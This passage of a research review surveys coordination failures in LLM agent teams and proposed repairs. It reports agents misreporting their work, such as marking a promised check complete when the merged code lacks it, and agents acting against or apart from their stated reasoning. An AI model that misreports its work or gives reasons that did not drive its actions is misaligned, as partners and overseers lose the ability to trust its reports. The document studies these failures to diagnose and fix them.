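| Placeholder misuse | An agent did not use an agreed integration point as agreed | 1.5% |
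| Parameter flow | One agent worked from an outdated version of an interface | 1.3% |
| Timing dependency | Agents agreed on an order of operations that did not survive the merge | 1.1% |

People checked 50 of the labelled runs and agreed with GPT-5 on 48. As with MAST, a sample of this size is weak evidence of how accurate the labels are for the symptoms at the bottom of the list. The rules also required evidence from the conversation to count a failure as a coordination failure, but the agents in the published example of dependency access sent no messages.

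#### Causes

To get from symptoms to causes, the researchers read 50 failed runs themselves and assigned each to one of three groups.

**Expectation** (42 percent) covers cases where an agent clearly says what it is doing and its partner proceeds as if it were not. This is close to ignored input. In one run, an agent announced that it would insert code defining a set of filters. Its partner had said it would call that code, but went ahead as if the code would not exist.

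**Commitment** (32 percent) covers cases where an agent doesn't do what it promised. In the main example, an agent wrote that it would add a check that "happens FIRST in get()", and later ticked off the implementation as complete. After the merge, the code for the check was missing. The partner had built on the promise and couldn't verify it because it couldn't see the other agent's copy of the code.

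Communication (26 percent) covers cases where the agents never establish the shared information that a decision needs. In one case, an agent asked its partner "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no reply.

The order of the three is uncertain. With 50 runs, an observed share of 32 percent is compatible with a true share of about 21 to 46 percent, and an observed share of 42 percent with a true share of about 29 to 56 percent.

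Khatua and colleagues trace unverifiable claims and broken commitments to commitment failures, but those two symptoms make up only 8 percent of the labels, while commitment failures make up 32 percent of the causes. One explanation is that a broken promise often shows up as a different symptom, such as a design that lost half its functionality in the merge. Another is that GPT-5 missed many broken promises, because spotting one means comparing an early message with code written much later. Under either explanation, the 3.7 percent for broken commitments is best read as a minimum.

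#### Later results

The version that Khatua and colleagues presented at a conference in October 2026 adds a comparison with people. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks and agents solved three in ten, so a pair can succeed even when the work is split. The best models also failed roughly half the tasks in which each agent could build its own feature alone.

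Only part of that half is a failure of coordination. If each agent succeeds at its own feature 85 percent of the time, both succeed in only 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72 percent of attempts, and the other 28 percent fail without any misunderstanding. Coordination failures could still account for a good deal of the half.

The gap between single agents and pairs is smaller for a newer model. In May 2026 the benchmark's project site, CooperBench (2026), reported GPT-5.5 at 56 percent alone and 51 percent in pairs that could also share code through the version-control tool git. The model, the agent program and the access to git had all changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the model alone. The agent program also affects the gap. On a subset of about 50 tasks, pairs trailed a single agent by 4 points in Codex and by 14 in the simpler mini-SWE-agent.

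Access to git introduced a new failure in which the two agents submitted identical code, often because each had pulled in the other's changes until only one feature was left. This happened in 32 percent of the tasks. In 72 percent of the failures, no tests ran, because the combined code would not apply or load.

In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged 183 of the 652 tasks faulty because the hidden tests demanded something that the instructions did not state or left ambiguous. A single feature affects 11 tasks because its test requires the exact words "Editing failed", while the instructions ask only for error handling. Without the 183 tasks, GPT-5.5 scores 66 percent alone and 59 percent in pairs, so the gap remains. On 47 of the remaining tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26 alone and 13 in pairs, which is as bad as the original results.

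Du and colleagues were also testing their own system on the benchmark, and leaving out these tasks improved its standing against the strongest rival. However, the list of faults is specific enough for others to check. If the list is right, anyone would have failed some of the tasks where GPT-5 labelled the failure as poor coordination. The list is also hard to reconcile with the human result, because people could hardly pass nine in ten tasks if more than a quarter were faulty, unless they worked on a cleaner subset or guessed well.

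### Detecting a mismatch by rule

CooperBench and MAST both use a language model to decide which label fits. When the right answer to each step is known in advance, a program can assign the labels instead. Ma and colleagues do this in their escape rooms, and their program also translates the errors into MAST's failure modes.

When the right answer is known, mismatches can be detected with a simple rule. A wrong action counts as a mismatch if the reasoning before it contains the right answer. For example, if a clue's answer is 48,213, an agent whose reasoning ends in 48,213 but whose output is 48,231 gets the label, while an agent that miscalculated from the start does not. The rule always gives the same result on the same trace, whereas an LLM annotator may not.

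The rule works well for long numbers, which rarely appear by accident, but badly for choices. An agent deciding which of five puzzles to attempt will probably name all five in its reasoning, so the right one is nearly always there and every wrong choice looks like a mismatch. The rule also doesn't distinguish a conclusion from an idea the agent considered and rejected. Because it applies only to wrong actions, it misses cases where an agent reasons its way to a wrong answer and then submits the correct one. Catching these cases would require comparing the action with the agent's final conclusion, which is easy only if the agent has to state that conclusion in a fixed place.

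Most real tasks have no answer key, so a language model usually does the checking. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, the model receives the purpose of the previous step, the action that this purpose implies, and the tool call the agent actually made. It then judges whether the type of action fits the purpose, whether the tool is suitable, and whether the action advances the task. The last judgment covers more than a mismatch, because an agent can follow its reasoning faithfully and still make no progress if the reasoning is bad.

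The full system, which looks for ten kinds of failure, correctly picked the failing step in 25 to 78 percent of one set of automatically generated traces, depending on the configuration, and in 22 to 34 percent of traces from a set of hand-built systems. These figures pool all the kinds of failure, so they don't measure how well the mismatch check works.

Ma and colleagues tested 25 error detectors, and their results suggest caution about any judge that has no labelled examples to learn from. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong action as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Language models that judged actions without examples scored 0.54 to 0.60, while the best detector trained on labelled actions scored 0.88. Errors in choosing the next puzzle were the hardest to detect, with an average score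 of 0.51 across the detectors. The language models tested were open Gemma 4 models, and a stronger judge might do better.

### Whether the reasoning drove the action

Both kinds of check rely on the written reasoning being a record of what the agent intended, which it may not be. A language model generates both its reasoning and its action as text that is likely to follow what came before. The reasoning becomes part of the context for the action and usually influences it. But the action also depends on the rest of the context and on the model's training, and the reasoning may not mention the influence that mattered most. Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out the step that explains the action.

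In the Phone Agent case, the app's documentation and the Supervisor's instruction disagreed about the username. If the agent's reasoning endorsed the phone number but the agent submitted the email address, the simplest explanation is that it followed the instruction rather than its reasoning. The label "acted against its own reasoning" would then describe the text accurately but explain the cause poorly. Prompting the agent to reason more carefully would not help much, because its reasoning was already right.

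Randomness can produce a mismatch as well. Suppose that after sound reasoning a model still picks the wrong action one time in 100. In a run of 50 steps, the chance of at least one mismatch is

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.39

if the steps are independent. A large share of runs can therefore carry the label although the agent follows its reasoning 99 percent of the time.

An agent's stated reasoning can also match its action without being the reason for it. For example, an agent may choose an action because a colleague sounded confident, then write a plausible argument that never mentions the colleague's tone. Annotators won't label such a case a mismatch, because the written reasoning supports the action. Counts of mismatches therefore measure how often the written reasoning conflicts with the action, not how often agents act for reasons other than the ones they give.

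To get closer to the cause, a researcher could rerun the agent many times from the same point, first with its original reasoning and then with the conclusion edited to say the opposite. If the action changes with the conclusion, the reasoning caused it. If the Phone Agent submits the email address in 90 of 100 runs either way, something else caused it. Removing the Supervisor's instruction would then show whether that instruction was the cause. Gong et al.'s test of a colleague's draft used the same logic, so it did not rely on what the agents wrote about the draft.

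Most of this difficulty does not arise with broken promises. If an agent tells its partner that a check will run, the partner first needs to know whether the code contains that check. If it doesn't, the partner can find out why later.

### Checking the work against the commitment

Instructions alone have helped only modestly. Khatua and colleagues repeatedly revised their prompt in response to failures, until it required agents to name exact line ranges and send a final status report, but they describe the gains as marginal. A required status report also adds another claim that the partner can't verify.

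In the successful runs, agents sometimes coordinated better without being told to. They divided the work by exact line numbers, or one offered two complete plans and the other chose between them. Such messages give a partner something specific to rely on, but the partner still has to trust that the sender will follow through.

In *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents that build connected parts of a codebase can't send each other free-form messages. Instead, each agent records the names of the functions its part will provide, how to call them and what they return. When the agent submits its code, the program that runs the agents compares the code with that record without running it. If the two provably differ, the program rejects the submission and reports the violation. The agent can then fix the code or revise the record. If it revises the record, every agent that depends on it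 must read the new version before finishing.

With Claude Opus 4.6 on one of the benchmarks, this check found a violation in at least one submission in 54 percent of tasks. CooperBench's rate for broken commitments was far lower, at 3.7 percent, but the two figures are not directly comparable. In this check, three agents submitted work on each task, one violation by any of them was enough to count the task, and some violations were only placeholder code that an agent had not yet replaced. Still, because a program found the violations by a fixed rule, this is some of the firmest evidence that a fairly recent model's work often departs from what it told its peers to expect.

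Across five models and three benchmarks, teams using the whole protocol passed an average of 52 percent of the hidden tests, a relative gain of 28 percent over teams with free-form messages and 11 percent over a single agent. But the protocol also passes on agents' findings about the code automatically, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the check. Adding the records and their checks as a separate step cut the number of tokens by 13 percent. The comparison covers only what a program can read from the code, so it would detect that a promised function was missing, but not that a function failed to do its promised check first.

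A runnable test can cover behaviour too. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), two agents work one after the other. The first writes a test for its own feature and has to pass it, and the second has to keep that test passing while it adds its own feature. On 14 tasks where the second agent had often broken the first one's work, the number of successes rose from 5 to 8. On two other sets it fell, from 9 to 8 of 14 and from 5 to 4 of 10. Each figure comes from a single run. The researchers had also used the same 14 tasks to diagnose the problem, and Huang and colleagues found that some failed runs succeed on a second try without any help, so some of the gain may have come from rerunning the tasks.

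Du and colleagues compared enforcement with instruction more directly. They tested new agents joining a software project with and without working rules from earlier teams, for example that a changed interface needs a review against the written specification and up-to-date test results. The agents' code passed 25.4 percent of the behavioural tests with no rules, 34.6 percent with the rules as text, and 41.2 percent when the program also enforced them. The advantage of enforcement over text was 6.5 points, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6, so its size is uncertain. Enforcement included both steering agents towards review work and blocking changes that broke a rule, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

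*Claim Plane* (2026) proposes enforcing only the changes that each agent has declared it intends to make. Its main test, on 30 CooperBench tasks, was still being planned in July 2026.

All these systems check what an agent has told the team. A check like the one in *Diagnosing with Insights*, which compares each action with the agent's private reasoning, could in principle run before the action takes effect and send any contradiction back to the agent. The published accuracy figures are for diagnosing runs that had already failed, so they don't measure how many failures such a check would prevent. The check would also stop a correct action if the agent's written reasoning was wrong.

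## Repairs to the whole system, and whether stronger models make them unnecessary

Most of the repairs tried so far each address a single kind of breakdown. Consilience, for example, prompts agents for facts that nobody has mentioned, and AgentAsk questions the messages that pass between them. A team that fails in several ways needs a broader repair. Its developer may also wonder whether the repair is worth making, since a stronger model could make it unnecessary in a few months. Cemri and colleagues argue in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* that better models will not be enough.

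### The argument from design

Their argument has three steps:

1. The same model fails less often in a better-designed system.
2. So the failures depend on the system's design, and not only on the model.
3. So better models alone will not remove them.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* compares agent teams to human organisations, which can fail catastrophically even when everyone in them is skilled. It concludes that stronger models alone won't remove the failures, but fairly calls this a conjecture, since it doesn't follow from the rest of the paper. Suppose a team loses a fact in 40 of 100 runs, and a checklist brings this down to 20. Design clearly matters in this case, but a stronger model might bring the number down to 5 without any checklist. To support the conclusion, a study has to change the model, keep the design the same, and find that the failures remain.

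Later papers sometimes leave out this caveat. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, attribute most failures to defects in coordination rather than to the model's ability, and cite MAST for this. But MAST's categories describe what went wrong and don't rule out the model as the cause. Cemri and colleagues classify departures from the task's requirements under system design, but say these departures can result from the design, an unclear request or the model's limits.

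### What the interventions changed

Cemri and colleagues tested the claim that design matters by changing two teams while keeping their models.

One repair to ChatDev rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it, because the chief product officer had been cutting off discussions with the chief executive. It also added instructions for the reviewing agents to look for edge cases specific to the task. A separate repair changed the workflow to repeat, up to a fixed number of rounds, until the chief technology officer confirmed that every review had been addressed.

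In AG2, a student agent and an assistant that could run Python worked on school mathematics. The new prompt was more clearly structured and had a section on verifying the answer. The new team had a coder, a verifier and a problem solver without tools, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

| Team and task | Original | New prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
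| ChatDev, short functions (HumanEval) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, 200 problems | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The ChatDev gains on the 32 programs look large, but they amount to 8, 11 and 13 solved programs. In the most favourable case, the new workflow solved all eight of the original programs and five more. If the two designs were equally good, the chance that all five differences would point the same way is

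2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.06

and any other pattern of wins and losses would be weaker evidence. There is a discrepancy in how the paper describes the larger gain, too. The main text credits a check against the task's high-level objective, while the detailed account describes the loop that ends with the technical chief's approval.

The AG2 results are more reliable because Cemri and colleagues repeated each configuration six times. With GPT-4, the new prompt raised accuracy by 5 points, about ten problems out of 200, but the new structure gave no significant gain (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, both changes gave a significant gain (p = 0.03). If Cemri and colleagues used the paired version of their test, 0.03 is the lowest value that six repetitions can produce, so the changed team beat the original in all six.

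So design can matter with the model held fixed, but its value also depends on the model. The same three-agent structure added 4.6 points with GPT-4o and less than 1 with GPT-4.

Restructuring a multi-agent system usually adds work as well as improving its organisation. A verifier and extra review rounds add model calls and give the system more text to draw on, and a single agent given the same additional calls and text might also have improved. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take this objection from Ao and colleagues, who proved that a performance difference between two designs can't be attributed to coordination when the designs differ in what information reaches the final decision.

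In their own experiment, they tried to avoid the problem by keeping the model (Claude Opus 4.6), the tools and the prompt template the same while organising the agents in five different ways. The agents in each design estimated the probabilities of 100 yes-or-no events on the prediction market Polymarket, without web search. The score was the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

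No two designs differed significantly once Nechepurenko and Shuvalov corrected for the number of comparisons. Five designs make ten pairs, so each difference needed a p-value below 0.005. A test of a hundred questions can detect only large differences, and the designs still used different amounts of computing. The test also has little bearing on withheld information, because every design used the same information and no agent started with private documents.

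#### What happened to the communication breakdowns

The changes to ChatDev and AG2 targeted roles, stopping and verification. None was written to make agents pass on facts, ask about unclear instructions or consider each other's messages. The closest was an instruction to AG2's problem solver to discuss its findings with the other agents, but all the agents were given the same mathematics problem.

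Cemri and colleagues also ran the LLM annotator before and after the changes. They report fewer failures across the different modes, with larger reductions from new structures than from new prompts. They don't separately discuss any of the four communication breakdowns, and a change in the rarest would be hard to detect in 32 runs, which would contain only 0.3 to 1.3 cases of withholding at the October 2025 rates. The results are therefore evidence that design affects success, but not that it reduces these four breakdowns.

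### Model and design together

The 400 runs on open models are more useful here because each of two systems was run with each of two models. The table shows the number of labels for the four communication breakdowns per 100 runs, and one run can have several labels.

| Model | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) | 153 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion) | 23 | 32 |

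MetaGPT had half as many of these labels as ChatDev with the weaker model, but slightly more with the stronger one. Replacing CodeLlama with Qwen, without any change in design, cut the labels by 85 percent in ChatDev and 56 percent in MetaGPT. Cemri and colleagues' conclusion depends on this comparison, and the result goes against it, at least for these systems and for a large gap in ability.

A stronger model seems to have done more to prevent missing questions than a ChatDev feature designed for that purpose, which encourages an agent to seek further details before it responds. With CodeLlama, the annotator found a missing question in 16 of 100 ChatDev runs, almost the same as in MetaGPT (15). With Qwen, the stronger model, the counts were 1 for ChatDev and 4 for MetaGPT.

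A newer model isn't always better, though. Within MetaGPT, GPT-4o had fewer coordination failures between agents than the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The framework's design also clearly mattered. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60 to 68 percent fewer system-design and coordination failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

### What stronger models have changed so far

None of the 2026 studies reruns MAST's own systems with current models, so the evidence comes from different tasks. It supports different conclusions for different breakdowns.

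Poorly coordinated code seems to do less damage than it used to. On CooperBench, pairs trailed a single agent by much less with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5, though the GPT-5.5 pairs could also share code through git. Even so, the check in *AECP* often detected mismatches between the code Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and what it had told its peers.

Agents still ignore input; Gemini 3 Flash, for example, often disregarded a stronger advisor. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, the gap between a team and a single agent was far larger for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 than for the older Opus 4.1. This doesn't necessarily mean newer models make worse teammates, because the gap can also be small when the single agent does badly.

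In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, lead agents running on GPT-5.6 still failed to contact colleagues. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the GPT-5.6 models were worse than GPT-5.5 at dividing information among their sub-agents. So withholding by orchestrators has not declined steadily with each release.

In their single-agent tests, Jha and colleagues counted 86 cases of step repetition, a failure unrelated to communication, for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. Such failures may well decline faster than communication failures as models improve, since an agent can avoid them without guessing what another agent knows.

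An agent can't use a fact that never enters its context, however strong its model is. A stronger model can only make the agent that has the fact more likely to send it, or the agent that needs it more likely to ask. A developer can remove the problem by giving one agent all the facts, but not if they belong to different organisations or don't fit in one context.

#### Replacing the team

A stronger model sometimes makes the team itself unnecessary. In Sowietzki and colleagues' experiment on SWE-bench Verified, the advisor solved more tasks alone than the weaker executor solved with advice at every opportunity.

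Running the advisor alone also cost more, at $45.90 compared with $11.48 for the executor alone and $22.09 for the version in which ARIA chose when to consult the advisor. ARIA's version solved 48 percent of the tasks and the advisor 62 percent, so ARIA's was about 38 percent cheaper per solved task. On the customer-service tasks, ARIA's version came within 5 points of the advisor for about a third of the cost. So even if the strongest model could do everything alone, many developers would still have a financial reason to pair it with a cheaper one, which would still need to act on the stronger model's advice.

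### Whether a message format is enough

Developers often try to improve communication by standardising messages, as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent (A2A) do for tools and agents from different providers. Cemri and colleagues think such protocols are often not enough to prevent failures between agents, because they saw these failures among agents that already shared a framework and understood each other's ordinary language. They suggest the cause is a failure of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what another agent knows and needs. Possible remedies include better message content and training aimed at this ability.

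This weakens Cemri and colleagues' argument against relying on better models alone. If the four breakdowns occur because agents can't infer what others need, a model that infers it better should have fewer breakdowns. They accept that a robust solution will probably combine better design with better models. Their argument is stronger for failures of role, workflow and verification.

The failures Cemri and colleagues found occurred between agents that share a language, so incompatible formats can't be the cause. But the agents' messages were unrestricted, so the failures don't show whether a format that dictates what a message must contain would help. They also list standardised protocols among their own proposed remedies for this category.

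Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested a stricter format called SEMAP. It sits on top of A2A and has three parts:

- A contract for each agent lists the inputs it needs and the outputs it must produce.
- Every message names its sender and receiver and carries a list of typed items, such as code or a review log.
- The work moves to the next stage only after passing a check.

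SEMAP was compared with a five-agent software team built in MetaGPT, and GPT-4o counted the failures in MAST's categories. On short functions, SEMAP reduced failures between agents from 27 to 5 with GPT-4.1-nano and from 10 to 3 with DeepSeek-V3. On whole programs, they stayed at 9 with GPT-4.1-nano and fell from 8 to 0 with DeepSeek-V3.

That effect is larger than Cemri and colleagues' pessimism about formats would suggest, but it is hard to attribute to the messages because SEMAP changed the contracts, messages and checks together. Mao and colleagues leave testing each one separately to future work. They also count labelled failures rather than solved tasks. A team could take up to five rounds on a development task, so if SEMAP's teams finished sooner, they had fewer chances to fail. The counts cover the whole category, so they don't show whether agents withheld less information or drifted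 off the task less.

A fixed message format can fail to cover the messages in which information is lost. HyperAgent's Planner already sends instructions in a fixed format, with one field for background and another for the request. That format doesn't cover replies to the Planner, where the fix was lost in the matplotlib and pylint traces.

### Rule-based checks at every hand-over

A program can also check each message against written rules before the next agent receives it. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, describes such a system. It works in four steps:

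1. Before the run, the developer writes a contract for the workflow. It lists, for example, required fields, price limits, approved suppliers and values that must stay the same throughout.
2. When one agent hands work to another, the program compares the message with the contract. No language model takes part, so the same message and contract always produce the same verdict.
3. In warning mode, the program records any violation and lets the work continue.
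4. In intervention mode, a serious violation stops the run or sends it to a recovery step, such as a human reviewer.

Two of the checks correspond to communication breakdowns. A check for required fields targets withheld information by rejecting messages that lack a listed fact. A check for consistency across hand-overs targets ignored input by detecting when a later agent changes a value that an earlier one established. In an insurance claim, it caught a change in the policyholder's identifier between two agents. Elina describes the link between its checks and MAST's failure modes as conceptual, and the experiments don't count either breakdown.

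The consistency check covers only a narrow part of ignored input. If an agent disregards another agent's advice to test its work again, no tracked value changes, so the program doesn't block it. The contract also has to allow for correct amendments, because they change tracked values.

#### Results and false alarms

Elina ran 522 trials in six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents, all on Claude Haiku 4.5. The trials included planted errors in data that the agents treated as reliable. A fixed seven-point test scored each run without a language model.

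The first published version reported improvements in all six workflows. Elina then found that several scoring programs had given credit for stopping early, even when nothing was wrong. The table gives the corrected score changes relative to the same workflow without checks.

| Workflow | Unexplained stops left out | Unexplained stops counted as failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales, lead to invoice | +29.1% | −15.9% | 8 of 20 stops |
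| Hospital triage | +11.1% | −60.8% | 17 of 22 |
| Software development | +0.8% | −23.1% | 3 of 7 |
| Process discovery | +7.7% | +7.7% | 0 of 5 |
| E-commerce | +10.6% | +8.3% | 1 of 18 |
| Health insurance | +19.1% | −21.1% | 6 of 22 |

The optimistic column compares only runs that finished or stopped at a verified defect. This removes the checker's worst mistakes from its score, and in hospital triage it leaves 9 of 25 pairs of runs. The pessimistic column is closer to what a user would experience if nobody stepped in to finish the stopped work.

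Elina read all 94 stops. Of these, 45 caught a planted error, 13 caught an error that nobody had planted, and one was a reasonable request for help. The other 35 were false alarms caused by faults in the checker. Most came from a setting that carried over from earlier trials and made the checks too strict. Eight occurred because the program treated a valid empty answer, such as no declared allergies, as missing information. Elina then corrected the faults and tested the corrections on saved outputs, but had not yet run new trials.

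The checks saved money when they stopped a faulty run early, because the later agents never ran. On the corrected comparison, the cost of model calls fell by 53 percent in insurance and 47 percent in business sales, but hardly at all in software development or process discovery. But a developer has to write, test and update the contract. Elina recommends starting in warning mode to see what the checks would have blocked. The complete system is also proprietary, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the results.

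Stronger models would make such checks less valuable, even if the checks worked as before. Several planted errors never spread because the model corrected them. If a stronger model made a third as many real errors and the checks still raised 35 false alarms, real catches would fall from 58 to about 19, and nearly two in three stops would be false alarms. A developer who upgrades the model therefore has to test the checks again.

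### Why a required field needs foresight

The check for required fields seems to solve withholding directly. In the failed AppWorld login, a form for reporting failed logins with a required "username format" field would have been enough, because the Phone Agent would have had to write "phone number", giving the Supervisor the missing fact.

But someone would have had to add that field, and the obvious reason to do so is that they knew username formats cause trouble. Like Han's routing of clue cards, a required field means the designer must decide before the run what is relevant, instead of leaving that to the agents.

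A simple formula shows when this helps. Let *q* be the share of decisive facts that the form covers, and *s* the share of the remaining facts that agents volunteer. If agents fill in every field correctly, the share that gets through is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*

Suppose agents volunteer half of the decisive facts without a form. An insurance company that has processed thousands of claims might write a form that covers 90 percent of those facts, which raises the share that gets through to 95 percent. For an unfamiliar task, the form might cover only 10 percent, which raises the share to just 55 percent. If agents then fill in the form and volunteer only 30 percent of the facts it omits, 37 percent get through, fewer than without the form. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest why the same check could work for claims processing and fail in open-ended research.

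A program can check that an agent has filled in a field such as "anything else the recipient should know", but not that it has written the right thing there. In the HiddenBench evacuation task, an agent that didn't think the river level mattered would write "nothing further" and pass the check.

Designers might do better to require information that is useful in many situations, such as the exact error text, the documentation consulted and any assumptions made. The Phone Agent's report would then probably have included the passage about phone numbers, even if the designer had never thought about usernames. Longer reports take more time to read, though, and a reader can still overlook the important fact.

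### Patches chosen by failure label

If a failure label reliably identified what went wrong, a program could choose the repair from the label. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, built a set of such patches, though they use them to test which failures cause others and not to repair running systems. Their MAST experiment used 393 recorded AG2 conversations about mathematics and worked as follows:

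1. GPT-4o located the step at which each labelled failure first occurred.
2. A program linked failure A to failure B if A usually came first and B was more common in traces that contained A. It found 43 such links and kept 23 after removing those that added little.
3. For each remaining link, GPT-4o rewrote the step containing A, using the patch template for that label, and then judged whether A was gone.
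4. GPT-4o wrote a continuation of the conversation from the patched step and judged whether B still occurred.
5. Hou and colleagues counted a link as confirmed if B disappeared in more than 15 percent of the successfully patched runs.

They confirmed 11 of the 23 links. One ran from reasoning-action mismatch to premature termination, which suggests that fixing the mismatch could prevent some early endings. The templates for the communication breakdowns work like this:

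| Breakdown | What the patch has to identify | How it rewrites the step |
|---|---|---|
| Information withholding | The withheld fact and why the other agent needs it | The agent shares the fact |
| Unasked clarification | The ambiguity and a question that would resolve it | The agent asks before proceeding |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | The stated reasoning and the action that contradicts it | Either one changes to match the other |
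| Ignored input | No template, because the label is not among the 13 in this experiment | – |

A patch based on the mismatch template can remove a label without fixing the problem. The template instructs the model to change either the reasoning or the action, whichever takes less work. If the Phone Agent reasons that it needs a phone number and then submits an email address, a patch could make the two match by rewriting the reasoning to favour the email address, but the login would still fail.

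GPT-4o had difficulty even finding the right step in cases of withholding. It located a step in 57 percent of them, the lowest share for any failure mode, compared with 95 percent for step repetition. This makes sense, because an agent can withhold information at many points in a conversation.

The confirmed links are also less secure than they look. The recorded conversations could not be restarted, so GPT-4o simulated how they would have continued, and in about 70 percent of trials the effect on the later failure could not be observed. The simulated continuations were compared with the original run, in which the later failure was always present, rather than with an unpatched rerun, and the threshold for confirming a link was only 15 percent. Huang and colleagues' reruns of AG2 on school mathematics often succeeded with the error left in, so some of EDGE's later failures could have disappeared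 without any patch.

#### From diagnosis to repair

A label-driven repair also needs accurate labels. Hou and colleagues used their links to help language models label traces. The model first labelled the trace, then checked it again for failures that the links suggested might follow. With GPT-5, the best-known of the newer models they tested, this raised recall, averaged over the failure modes, from 20 to 26 percent. Precision was 29 percent, so if every label triggered a patch, roughly seven in ten patches would address failures that were not in the reference labels. The reference labels come mostly from MAST's own LLM annotator, so some of the disagreement may be its error rather than GPT-5's.

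The extra pass adds little computing time. For three open models, it raised the average time to label all 393 traces from 19.2 to 24.9 minutes on four A100 processors, not counting the work of building and testing the links. MAST's original annotator cost about $1.80 per trace, which matters more than the added time to a developer who wants to check every run.

The harder problem is timing, because the withholding patch starts from a description of a past failure that identifies the fact nobody shared. To repair a run in progress, a program would have to work out which fact was missing before the run failed. Hou and colleagues leave such a repair loop to future work because testing it would require rerunning multi-agent systems on a large scale.
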